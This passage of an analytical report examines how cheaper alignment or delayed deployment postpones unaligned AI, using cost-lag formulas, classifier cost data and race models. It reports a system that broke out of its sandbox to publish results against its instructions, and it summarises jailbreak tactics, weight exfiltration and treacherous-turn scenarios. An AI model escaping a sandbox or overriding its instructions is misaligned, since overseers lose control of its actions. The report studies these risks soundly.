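# How much time for AI alignment can be bought by cutting its cost or slowing deployment

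## The question, its origin and its terms

AI alignment is the work of getting artificial intelligence systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described the task on the 80,000 Hours podcast as building systems that are "trying to do the thing that we want them to do". *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), a paper for institutions that might support alignment work, defines alignment as the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended. A system that tries to help but misreads an instruction would be aligned under Christiano's definition but not under the paper's.

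The difficulty arises because developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that scores well on some measure, rather than by writing out its aims, and the measure is seldom quite what they want. Christiano's examples were profits, visits to a website and users pressing a button to say that the system did well. These are all easy to train for, but a world run by machines that pursue them could gradually move far from what people care about.

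Unaligned AI means a system whose aims differ from those its developers intend and which is capable enough to do catastrophic harm. A chatbot that flatters its users has a similar fault, but it does not count because it cannot do harm on that scale. Researchers who expect unaligned AI have asked how long its deployment can be delayed. They have looked mainly at making alignment cheaper and getting developers to wait.

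### Why a developer might deploy an unaligned system

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano said that nobody yet knew how to build AI that is as effective as possible and also reliably does what people want. A developer therefore has to trade effectiveness against reliability. Competition pushes it towards effectiveness, so it may knowingly deploy a less reliable system. Christiano called competitive pressure "in some sense" the only reason there is a problem, but qualified this by saying that even without rivals, many people would deploy AI as soon as it was practical, to get richer sooner, and the problem might be a third as large. He meant more than arms races, because whoever develops technology faster tends to end up with a larger share of the world's resources, with or without a conflict.

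A developer that takes the danger seriously can still conclude that it should race. Joe Carlsmith gives an example with invented numbers in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. (He works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, but wrote the piece in a personal capacity.) Two countries could each build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The chance of human extinction is 50% if the first country builds it first and 60% if its rival does. If the rival is already rushing, the first country does better to rush too. But suppose the chance falls to 10% if neither rushes. A country that then rushes anyway raises its own risk by 40 percentage points, so it may well prefer to wait as long as it expects the other to wait.

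Carlsmith concludes that AI development need not be a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. This is only partly encouraging, because it depends on both sides believing in the danger, and Carlsmith grants that a side that doesn't will rush regardless.

A developer can also deploy an unaligned system unknowingly, because its tests did not reveal the fault. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small-scale case. The company gave some of its staff monitored access to a system built to work alone for very long periods, and the system failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured. During one internal exercise, it had instructions to post its results only to the company's chat service, but the rules of the public contest it was working on asked for results on a public website. The system spent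 about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and then published its results on the website. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and later restored limited use. Nothing in this account suggests that the system was capable of catastrophe, and the monitoring worked, but the company learned of the fault by using the system.

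A post on Anthropic's alignment blog takes a more hopeful view of detection. If an early system of roughly human generality were misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, the post's author expects that some known technique could expose this in time, "perhaps, but not necessarily, before deployment". That proviso makes the post compatible with OpenAI's experience, because detection can be feasible in general and still come too late to stop the first use.

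More time before that first use would help because alignment research is slow. If researchers have not learned enough to make the next generation of systems safe, and developers build it anyway, the mistake may be impossible to correct. Carlsmith holds that time still matters when AI systems do most of the alignment research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the nonprofit AI Futures Project, said in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* that society as a whole would also get longer to prepare. But people would wait longer for the benefits of safe AI, and Carlsmith worries that international restraint could concentrate power over the technology or give authoritarian states an advantage. He still favours building the ability to slow down.

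### Cheaper alignment or longer waiting

Alignment cost is the extra compute, labour or time needed to align a system, or the performance lost by aligning it. The literature often calls it the alignment tax. Most discussion assumes a cost somewhere between two extremes. At one extreme the cost is zero, and no developer has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. At the other, aligning a system destroys all its usefulness, so developers must choose between an unaligned system and none.

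Christiano divides the remedies into those that reduce this cost and those that get developers to pay it. To reduce it, researchers can advance the kinds of algorithm that are already easy to align, or take whichever algorithm performs best and look for an aligned version that costs little more. Paying it depends on will and agreement. A cautious company may accept a worse product, a government may forbid the unsafe one, or several companies or governments may promise each other to hold back.

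His early essay *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* makes much the same distinction, with rough numbers. He measures a system's efficiency against the cheapest system that can do the same task, so a safe system with 10% efficiency costs ten times as much as its best unsafe competitor. He thought there was a good chance that society could handle a 10% gap, but pretty unlikely that it could handle a tenfold one. He estimated that with a tenfold productivity advantage, investors in unsafe systems would multiply their share of influence by 30 to 1,000 within a decade, depending on the initial growth rate, so a handful of defectors would be enough to defeat society's efforts to manage the gap. Raising safe systems from 10% to 90% efficiency is therefore worth much more than raising them from 1% to 10%, and the last few points up to 100% matter little.

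These figures are guesses, and the model behind them is deliberately crude. The claim that strength in one remedy can make up for weakness in the other is more likely to hold up. Informal cooperation among researchers might be enough if safe systems were only slightly less efficient than unsafe ones, but Christiano would have been surprised to see an international agreement hold if unsafe systems were many times more efficient.

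Both measures follow from this division. A developer knowingly deploys an unaligned system when the cost of aligning it is more than the developer will accept. Cutting the cost makes the developer more likely to accept it. Slowing deployment is a way of accepting it, because a developer that waits for the aligned version gives up months in which it could have used the unaligned one. Waiting also gives researchers time to reduce the cost.

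This report treats cheaper alignment as a way of buying time, not as a cure. In *Handling destructive technology*, Christiano (2016) wrote that solving "AI control", his earlier name for the problem, would be just "delaying the inevitable" with respect to the need for global coordination, but he thought it worth doing anyway. A method that aligns one generation of systems cheaply may also fail, or become expensive, on the next.

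The value of either measure depends on what researchers can do with the extra time. Christiano debated this in December 2022 with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Alfour had spoken of a race to the bottom, and Christiano asked whether he meant low investment in alignment or an unwillingness to slow down. Alfour was more worried that money and time would not produce useful research at all, because funders struggle to recognise good work and researchers get little feedback on abstract ideas. Christiano disagreed, because he expected researchers to reproduce many of the relevant failures in weaker systems and measure whether a remedy worked. If Alfour is right, a month of delay does little for alignment.

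### Training, internal use and release

A developer can delay at three points. It can delay training, the long computation that produces a system. It can train the system but delay internal use, so that neither its staff nor its other software relies on it. Or it can use the system internally and delay only the public release.

Company safety policies have concentrated on tests before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains why this is not enough. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, compares the practice with crash tests for cars, which make sense because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI system, however, can do harm before it has any customers. Thieves can steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and employees can misuse it in secret. If the system has unintended aims,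 it could also sabotage further AI research, copy its weights to hardware outside the company's control or win over human supporters. METR adds that some of this could happen even during training.

Delaying only the release leaves much of the danger in place, and that part is the most relevant to unaligned AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, starts from the expectation that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them. A system withheld from the public may therefore be helping to build its own successor. A later release does keep the system away from malicious customers, and METR considers testing at release probably necessary. It also asks companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to forecast them before training.

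The three steps also differ in how easily a company can undo them. It can withdraw a product from the public, which ends misuse by outside customers, and it can tell its staff to stop using a system. Training is harder to reverse, because once the weights exist someone may steal them, even if the company never uses the system again.

That makes a delay in training the most thorough of the three, but it also leaves alignment researchers without the system they need to test their ideas. A broad halt can also interrupt alignment work. When OpenAI suspended many of its computing jobs in August 2026 to tighten security, it gave priority to moving safety and alignment work into the secured environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

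Authors disagree on which of these steps the word "deployment" covers. METR mostly reserves it for release, while *AI Behind Closed Doors* also applies it to internal use. The wider sense is the useful one for unaligned AI, and it counts a system as deployed once the company's own staff rely on it every day, even if the company keeps it from the public for a year.

### Delay, calendar time and research time

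Delay is how much later a developer deploys unaligned AI with a measure in place than without it. The definition compares two possible dates, and deployment happens on at most one of them. In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments act together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Their action delays superintelligence, whether aligned or not, by ten years. AI Futures Project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, so the ten years illustrate the definition but are not evidence of what governments could achieve.

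A pause can be longer than the delay it causes. If a company holds back an unaligned system for six months but a rival deploys one on the day the company had planned to, unaligned AI arrives no later than it would have. The same is true if the company would have spent those six months waiting for chips anyway.

Delay is measured in calendar time, the ordinary time between two dates. A company that moves a deployment from March to September gains six months of calendar time even if its alignment team does no work during those months. Research time is an amount of research, measured by how long human researchers would need to do it without AI help. If the team uses AI assistants to do a year's worth of unaided research between March and September, it gains twelve months of research time in six months of calendar time.

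Even without AI, the amount of research done does not depend only on calendar time. In the simplest model, it is the number of researchers multiplied by their rate of work and by the time they have, so doubling any one of the three has the same effect. Real projects depart from this model because newcomers need training, some experiments take a fixed number of weeks, and a second team may repeat the first team's work. Other things, such as the passage of a law, depend only on calendar time.

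These distinctions began to matter in practice in 2026, when AI systems took over part of AI research and leading developers began to speak of pacing their work. The system that, by OpenAI's account, slipped out of its sandbox was doing AI research at the time. It was competing to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a better way to lower the learning rate, the setting that controls how much a model changes at each step. Several later record entries cited its method, including one by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7. Systems with such skills can fit more research into each calendar month, both on alignment and on building more powerful AI. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had temporarily slowed its scaling because the risks of developing and testing models internally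 grow with the models' capabilities.

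## How an alignment cost becomes a lag in months

Expressing an alignment cost in months makes it easier to compare with a pause. The cost lag is the number of months by which an aligned system trails an unaligned one built with the same resources. If a developer could finish an unaligned system in January but an equally capable aligned one only in April, the cost lag is three months.

### The kinds of alignment cost

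Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI, sorts the costs of alignment into three groups in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is the ability a model loses through alignment. A development tax is the effort and money that go into aligning the model, including researchers' time, compute and pay for the people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a newly trained model into one aligned well enough to use. Leike has no separate group for running cost, the extra computing a safeguard needs whenever someone uses the model, because he treats extra computing as a way to measure lost performance.

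Suppose an aligned model does worse than the unaligned one on some task, but matches it by writing two answers and keeping the better one. It then uses twice as much compute, so the alignment tax is 100%. If the model needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, Leike puts the tax at 40%. It should be 30%, because the unaligned model also writes one answer for each of those tasks, so only three of the four are extra.

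The performance tax can also be negative. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3, with human feedback to follow instructions. InstructGPT scored somewhat lower than GPT-3 on tests of question answering and translation, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training data back in. But human raters preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, because the original had not been trained to help them.

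Alignment work can take months even when it costs little compared with developing the model. Leike roughly guesses that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. The alignment work for GPT-3 took about nine months because its steps had to be done in order: collecting examples, training on them, collecting people's comparisons of answers, training again and evaluating the result. By the time of the post, OpenAI could do this in about three months by reusing data and code.

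How large an alignment tax is acceptable depends on what the system is for. Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch. A system that does alignment research for its own developer doesn't have to compete for customers, so he thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable there. If the alignment work for a new model would cost 1% of the model's development budget before the tax, a tax of 1,000% raises that to only 11%. This argument fails if the tax rises steeply with each generation of models.

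### From extra compute to months

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a better algorithm halves the computing power needed for a given result, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

Suppose that the effective compute behind the best systems grows G-fold a year, and that an aligned system needs k times as much of it as an unaligned system of the same ability. On the day the unaligned system becomes possible, the aligned one is still out of reach. It becomes possible once effective compute has grown k-fold. After L years effective compute has grown by a factor of G to the power L, so the wait is over when that factor equals k. Taking logarithms gives

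cost lag in years = ln k / ln G

and multiplying by 12 gives months. With compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms becoming three times as efficient, G is 15. An aligned system that needs 25% more effective compute (k = 1.25) is then about one month behind. One that needs twice as much is about three months behind, and one that needs ten times as much is about ten months behind.

Because the lag grows with the logarithm of the cost, each halving of the cost saves the same three months, whether k falls from 10 to 5 or from 2 to 1. Christiano's early estimates compare raising safe systems from 1% to 10% efficiency with raising them from 10% to 90%, and each improvement would save about ten months. Since the savings are about equal, his preference for the second improvement has to rest on which gaps society can manage.

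The fivefold growth in compute is the better supported of the two rates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. That rate may not continue, since the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Developers could respond by using more chips per run.

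Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly twofold to sixfold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates. In one, the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, or about 2.7-fold a year. Another, based on the prices of running openly available models, is 3.2-fold a year, with an interval from 1.5 to 6.8. Threefold is a reasonable middle value. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly and gets estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10, but it describes this method as quite unreliable.

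A single yearly rate may also be the wrong way to describe algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The gains were also far smaller for models trained with little compute. A growth rate for algorithms is thus an average over a few large jumps, and part of it depends on compute continuing to grow.

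The table shows how much this uncertainty matters. The first row combines fourfold growth in compute with twofold growth in algorithmic efficiency, and the third row combines sixfold growth in each. In the last row, G is 15 squared, which means two years of progress at the present rate happen in one year.

| Growth of effective compute per year | Lag if k = 1.25 | Lag if k = 2 | Lag if k = 10 | Factor equal to three months of testing |
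|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 1.3 months | 4.0 months | 13.3 months | 1.7 |
| 15-fold | 1.0 months | 3.1 months | 10.2 months | 2.0 |
| 36-fold | 0.7 months | 2.3 months | 7.7 months | 2.4 |
| 225-fold | 0.5 months | 1.5 months | 5.1 months | 3.9 |

The lag changes by less than a factor of two between 8-fold and 36-fold growth. If compute growth slowed to the 2.5-fold rate of new chips while algorithms still improved threefold, the result would be close to the first row. G is therefore known well enough for this calculation, and the main uncertainty is k.

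### Testing takes the same time at any speed

Some alignment costs don't scale with compute. If a developer tests every system for three months before using it, the aligned system is three months late however fast the field is moving. But the faster the field moves, the more progress it makes in those months. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it roughly doubles in three months, so the wait is as great a disadvantage as needing twice the compute. At 225-fold growth a year, effective compute nearly quadruples in the same time.

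Faster progress therefore has opposite effects on the two kinds of cost. It shortens the lag from a proportional cost, because the developer obtains the extra compute sooner, but it widens the capability gap caused by a fixed delay. A developer whose aligned system needs twice the compute and three months of testing faces both. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that developer is about six months behind, or a factor of four in effective compute. If it grows 225-fold a year, the lag falls to four and a half months, but the gap in effective compute rises to a factor of nearly eight.

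A developer that counts only the months of delay would conclude that the alignment cost had fallen, even though its customers would see a wider gap between its product and an untested rival. So if AI systems speed up research, shortening the tests may become more valuable than reducing the compute that alignment needs. The drop from nine months to three that Leike reports suggests that this is possible for a familiar procedure. It is harder when the test requires watching a system work for weeks.

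### The falling price of safety classifiers

The best record of a safety cost over time comes from Anthropic's classifiers. These are separate models that read conversations and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their main purpose is to stop jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two versions of a defense against jailbreaks. An early prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks, but it refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing to be practical. A later version used less computing and cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% on 10,000 test prompts. It added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, a difference too small to be statistically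 significant.

The cost then rose before it fell. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers had learned to split a harmful request across pieces of computer code, or to have the model answer in code words, so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked dangerous by itself. The researchers responded with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the prompt. It cut the rate of serious vulnerabilities by about half and used 50% more computing.

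To reduce the compute needed, they had a small classifier screen every conversation and pass only the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a larger classifier. The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple calculation on internal activity that the protected model already produces. The probe adds almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of conversations.

| Version | Computing used (older version = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real requests refused |
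|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The compute required fell by a factor of almost 30 from the older version to the final one. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the remaining overhead at roughly 1% for the traffic of its model Claude Opus 4.0. Some of the reduction came from ordinary engineering. Using a newer model for the larger classifier and running it more efficiently cut compute threefold, before any savings from the first screening stage.

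In the researchers' own comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% of requests with the older classifiers to 0.05% with the final version. Anthropic reports an 87% drop because it starts from 0.38%, the rate in the small 2025 sample. The two intermediate versions refused fewer requests than the final one. The lowest vulnerability rate is based on only one serious vulnerability, found in about 198,000 attempts.

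If effective compute for training grows 15-fold a year, an overhead of 23.7% corresponds to a lag of just under a month, and one of 1% to little more than a day. These estimates may be too low, because a classifier adds to the cost of running a model, which falls more slowly than that compute grows. Multiplying the 3.2-fold yearly gain in running efficiency by the 49% yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar that Epoch AI reports gives a rate of about 4.8-fold a year, which makes the lags 1.6 months and a little over two days. At either rate, about a year of work removed nearly all of the lag that this safeguard caused.

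### Lost reasoning and readable reasoning

Safety training can have a much higher alignment cost than a classifier. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful questions. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. One version of the training used examples with a short fixed thought and a flat refusal, and the other used examples from SafeChain, a dataset with long reasoning before each answer.

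Before the safety training, the model averaged 63.4% on three tests of mathematics and science and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful questions. Training on flat refusals cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but test accuracy fell to 32.5%, below the 40.8% the underlying model had scored before it was trained to reason. SafeChain reduced both figures less, accuracy to 56.3% and harmful answers to 30.8%. Another model, derived from DeepSeek-R1, lost one percentage point on the science test with SafeChain, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model lost eight points and became no safer.

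The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so nearly all of the alignment cost was lost accuracy. Converting that loss into months requires knowing how much extra compute would restore the accuracy, which Huang and colleagues did not test. They deliberately used a simple procedure, adding a small set of safety examples after the reasoning training, so their result probably overstates what a careful developer would lose.

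Researchers have since tried to avoid the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists approaches such as choosing better safety examples or freezing the parts of the model most important for reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains the model on moderately difficult examples using reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and receives rewards that a program can check. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the methods it reviewed reduced the loss, but a slight loss remained. It is clearer that the loss is shrinking than by how much, because these studies don't form a series like the one for classifiers.

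A developer may also give something up to keep a model's chain of thought readable, so that a second model can check it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls this sacrifice a monitorability tax. To study it, OpenAI trained a family of models whose initial training compute differed by up to a factor of 100, then gave them all the same further training in mathematics, science and programming. It ran each model with different amounts of reasoning and compared how well a monitor could predict the model's behaviour.

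*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines the measure as the product of two rates: how often the monitor detects a behaviour that is present, and how often it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. Guessing scores 0.25. A monitor that is right 90% of the time in both cases scores 0.81.

OpenAI found that a small model reasoning at length was easier to monitor than an equally capable large model reasoning briefly, but it used more compute. Spending that extra compute on longer reasoning by the large model would produce a slightly more capable system that was harder to monitor. OpenAI says that choosing the small model means giving up only a little capability. The amount depends on which models and how much reasoning one compares, so there is no single k to put into the formula. There is also no earlier measurement to show a trend. OpenAI trained each model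 only once and left out the time users spend waiting for longer reasoning.

This alignment cost could rise. Larger models can do more reasoning internally for each word they write, so OpenAI expected them to be harder to monitor at the same level of ability. But reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce monitorability in two of OpenAI's largest training runs, though the company warns that much larger runs might.

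### Cost as a function of capability

These figures apply to particular systems and may change as systems become more powerful. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) asks how much safety work a dangerous technology needs at each level of capability. He measures capability and safety by the dollars or months of research spent on each, and calls the required ratio of safety to capability the safety tax. At a tax of 10%, a developer that has spent $1 billion on capability needs to have spent $100 million on safety. The tax covers both safety research and applying its results, so it is broader than the overhead of a classifier.

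Some safety problems are "once-and-done". After engineers invented error-correcting codes, they could send signals reliably over noisy lines with little overhead. Others are ongoing, like computer security, where each advance in the technology opens new ways to attack it. Many problems mix the two. Cotton-Barratt expects the required tax to start low, because a weak technology needs little protection. It would then peak while much of the safety research remains undone, and level off once nothing important is left to discover.

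He thinks the height of the peak matters most for whether developers can coordinate to pay the tax. A peak of 0.1% should be fairly easy to manage, but if developers had to spend a thousand times as much on safety as on capability, they would need very serious coordination. A sudden peak is harder to manage than a gradual one, especially if capability also advances in jumps. He puts less weight on how long the peak lasts and where the tax finally settles.

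The shape of this function also determines how the cost lag changes over time. For a once-and-done problem, k and the lag stay constant after the problem is solved. For an ongoing problem, suppose that k starts at 1 and doubles whenever the effective compute of the unaligned system grows tenfold. At G = 15, this adds about three months to the lag for every ten months of unaligned progress. After three years, an aligned system would be almost eleven months behind, despite starting with no lag. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why a small k today is weak evidence of a small k later. Cotton-Barratt expects the peak for AI to come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, and nobody has measured the cost for such systems.

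The measured safeguards also do a different job from alignment. Classifiers stop people from misusing a model, refusal training teaches it which requests to decline, and monitoring can expose misbehaviour that shows up in its written reasoning. Even with all three, a very capable system could have aims its developers did not intend. Leike expects today's training methods to stop working once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate, and he warns that the fall from nine months to three is therefore weak evidence about future systems. Developers are also more likely to adopt safeguards that are already cheap. For example, Anthropic's first prototype was robust, but its cost kept it out of use.

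The formula also assumes that developers could build an aligned version if they had enough compute. If nobody knows how to align a system, more compute does not help, and the lag lasts as long as the research does. Even where a method exists, developers may disagree about how much safety work is enough. Cotton-Barratt expects that, for a poorly understood danger such as AI, the amounts of work needed to reach different levels of risk will differ widely. If one developer believes that an aligned system needs 10% more effective compute and another believes that it needs a hundred times as much, the first would expect a lag of about two weeks and the second a lag of about twenty months.

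## How far cheaper alignment postpones unaligned AI

The argument that cheaper alignment postpones unaligned AI assumes that developers prefer an aligned system at equal cost and will wait for one, but only up to a limit. This limit, the tolerated lag, is the largest cost lag a developer accepts before deploying an unaligned system instead. More capable systems are harder to align, so the cost lag grows towards the limit. Alignment research reduces the cost lag, so developers deploy unaligned systems later.

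People dispute every step of this, but if all of it is true, the delay depends on how fast research works compared with how fast the problem grows.

### A simple model of the date

The following model is an illustration made up for this purpose, and its numbers are not estimates. An aligned system starts level with an unaligned one. Rising capability adds a months to the cost lag each year, and research removes b months a year. After t years the lag is (a − b) × t months, so it reaches a tolerated lag of M months after

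years until unaligned deployment = M / (a − b)

as long as b is smaller than a. With M = 6 and a = 6, a developer that gets no help from research deploys unaligned AI after one year. If research removes three months of lag a year, the developer holds out for two years, and if research removes five months, for six.

| Lag removed by research per year (b) | M = 6, a = 6 | M = 6, a = 7 | M = 12, a = 6 |
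|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 1.0 years | 0.9 years | 2 years |
| 3 months | 2.0 years | 1.5 years | 4 years |
| 4 months | 3.0 years | 2.0 years | 6 years |
| 5 months | 6.0 years | 3.0 years | 12 years |

Raising b from zero to three months adds one year, and raising it from three to five adds four more. Research adds the most time when it almost keeps pace with the problem, because the lag then grows towards the limit very slowly. The forecast is also least reliable in that case, because nobody can measure either rate to within a month, and at b = 5, raising a from six months to seven cuts the time from six years to three.

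Tolerating a longer lag and doing research to shorten it also multiply each other's effect. Doubling the tolerated lag from 6 to 12 months postpones unaligned AI by one extra year without research, but by six extra years if research removes five months of lag a year. A one-time improvement that cuts the lag by three months adds half a year in the first case and three years in the second.

These rates are demanding when expressed as compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the lag grows by six months a year, the compute needed for alignment, relative to an unaligned system, almost quadruples every year. To remove three months of lag a year, researchers must halve this relative compute annually, and to remove five months they must cut it to a third. The falling cost of Anthropic's classifiers and the faster alignment procedure at OpenAI are weak evidence that researchers could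 sustain such rates for a system capable of catastrophe.

### A window in which aligned AI is already useful

Cheaper alignment may also give people a useful aligned system before unaligned systems become dangerous, even if no one is willing to wait for one. This argument comes from the comments on Buck Shlegeris's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022). RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT. A reader asked why a method that brings out more of a model's abilities should be any safer. A researcher who writes as davidad replied with the best argument he could construct, though he had doubts about it.

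Let P1 be the performance AI needs to help people through the dangerous period, and let P2 be the higher performance it needs for a successful treacherous turn, an attack by a system that has so far pretended to cooperate. An alignment method turns an unaligned system with performance P into an aligned one with performance λP, where λ lies between 0 and 1. The performance of the best unaligned systems rises gradually. Aligned AI becomes useful when λP reaches P1, and unaligned AI becomes dangerous when P reaches P2, so a larger λ makes it more likely that aligned AI becomes useful first.

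If effective compute is the measure of performance and grows G-fold a year, the window between the two dates has a length of

window in years = ln(λ × P2 / P1) / ln G

Suppose that AI needs four times as much effective compute to be dangerous as to be useful, again an invented figure, and that G is 15. A method that keeps all of the performance (λ = 1) gives a window of about six months. Lower values of λ shorten the window by the cost lag, to about three months at λ = 0.5 and to zero at λ = 0.25, where aligned AI becomes useful just as unaligned AI becomes dangerous.

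davidad was sceptical of three of his premises: that danger needs more performance than usefulness does, that a method keeps a fixed share of performance, and that performance rises gradually. The window is sensitive to all of them. If danger needs only twice the compute of usefulness, a method with λ = 0.5 leaves no window. Gradual growth is doubtful because developers train systems in generations. With a new generation every six months, effective compute jumps almost fourfold each time. At λ = 0.5 the chance that any generation lands inside the window is then only about one in two.

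Rohin Shah, another commenter, offered a version of the argument that needs fewer assumptions. He separates performance at the useful task from performance at a treacherous turn, and lets an alignment method affect the two differently. If one method brings out more of the useful ability than another but no more of the ability to attack, it is at least as likely to produce a system that is useful and not yet dangerous. This holds even if danger does not need the higher performance or if progress comes in jumps. But the conclusion is weaker, and it doesn't give the length of the delay in months. Shah added that two methods will bring out the ability to attack equally only on average, so the conclusion no longer strictly follows, though he still thought the argument strong.

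### Developers that tolerate almost no lag

Both the model and everyday experience of competition suggest asking what happens if M is close to zero. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this is how rational developers behave in a race. Two rivals each decide whether to deploy first. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is aligned and worth V to the leader, and otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each side D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

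leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term appears in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares leading with following, and the developer deploys as soon as πV exceeds I. If I = 1 and π = 0.5, it deploys once V passes 2, whether D is 10 or 1,000. A developer without a rival would compare deploying with not deploying, and with D = 10 it would wait until V reached 12. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows.

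If Tan is right, a racing developer would choose alignment only if it were free. Cheaper alignment would then barely postpone unaligned AI in the model above, because M / (a − b) is close to zero for any b less than a.

However, the catastrophe cancels only because Tan assumes that the rival would deploy anyway, with the same chance of failure. If one side's restraint leads the other to wait as well, both gain time for safety research, π rises, and D matters again. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. He attributes the difference to timing, since their developers choose before the race begins and his are already in it. His evidence that real developers minimise alignment costs is fairly thin. It includes OpenAI's 2024 decision to disband its team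 for aligning superintelligence, which does not show that the company would refuse even a short lag. OpenAI's temporary slowdown in August 2026 suggests some tolerance for delay, although its purpose was to tighten security, not to wait for an aligned system.

Even in Tan's model, better alignment helps by making deployment safer, though it doesn't delay it. If research raises π from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of catastrophe falls from 50% to 10%, but the threshold for deployment also falls, from 2 to about 1.1, so AI arrives sooner.

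A developer that considers itself safer than its rival has a further reason to hurry, as in Carlsmith's example of the two countries. Tan calls this the saviour premium, which equals D times the difference between the two developers' chances of success. With I = 1 and D = 10, a believed advantage of ten percentage points offsets the whole cost of deployment, so the developer deploys at any positive value of V. A cheap alignment method that one company keeps secret could therefore speed up the race, while publishing it would remove part of the reason to go first.

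There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such a contest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of players chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an unsafe one moved the player one and a half steps and earned more immediately, but raised that player's own risk of a setback. Players often chose unsafe development, even when the risk could rise to 90%. Contrary to the preregistered hypotheses, unsafe choices were about as common with a maximum risk of 60% as with 90%, and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict them.

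An exploratory analysis of 338 participants found that a rival's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe move in the next round. Players also tended to take more risks when they were behind, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. These games are weak evidence about companies because the stakes were small and players risked only their own payoff, not a shared catastrophe. Still, the result suggests that a developer's tolerance, M, is not fixed. If it shrinks by one month a year as rivals cut corners, the time in the model falls from six years to three at b = 5, but only from 12 months to about 10 at b = 0.

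Racing may also change the other two numbers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that faster development leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, and that competition draws human and AI labour away from that research. In the model, this raises *a* and lowers *b*. If *a* goes from 6 to 8 and *b* from 5 to 4, a developer with a tolerated lag of six months deploys unaligned AI after a year and a half instead of six years.

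### The least careful developer

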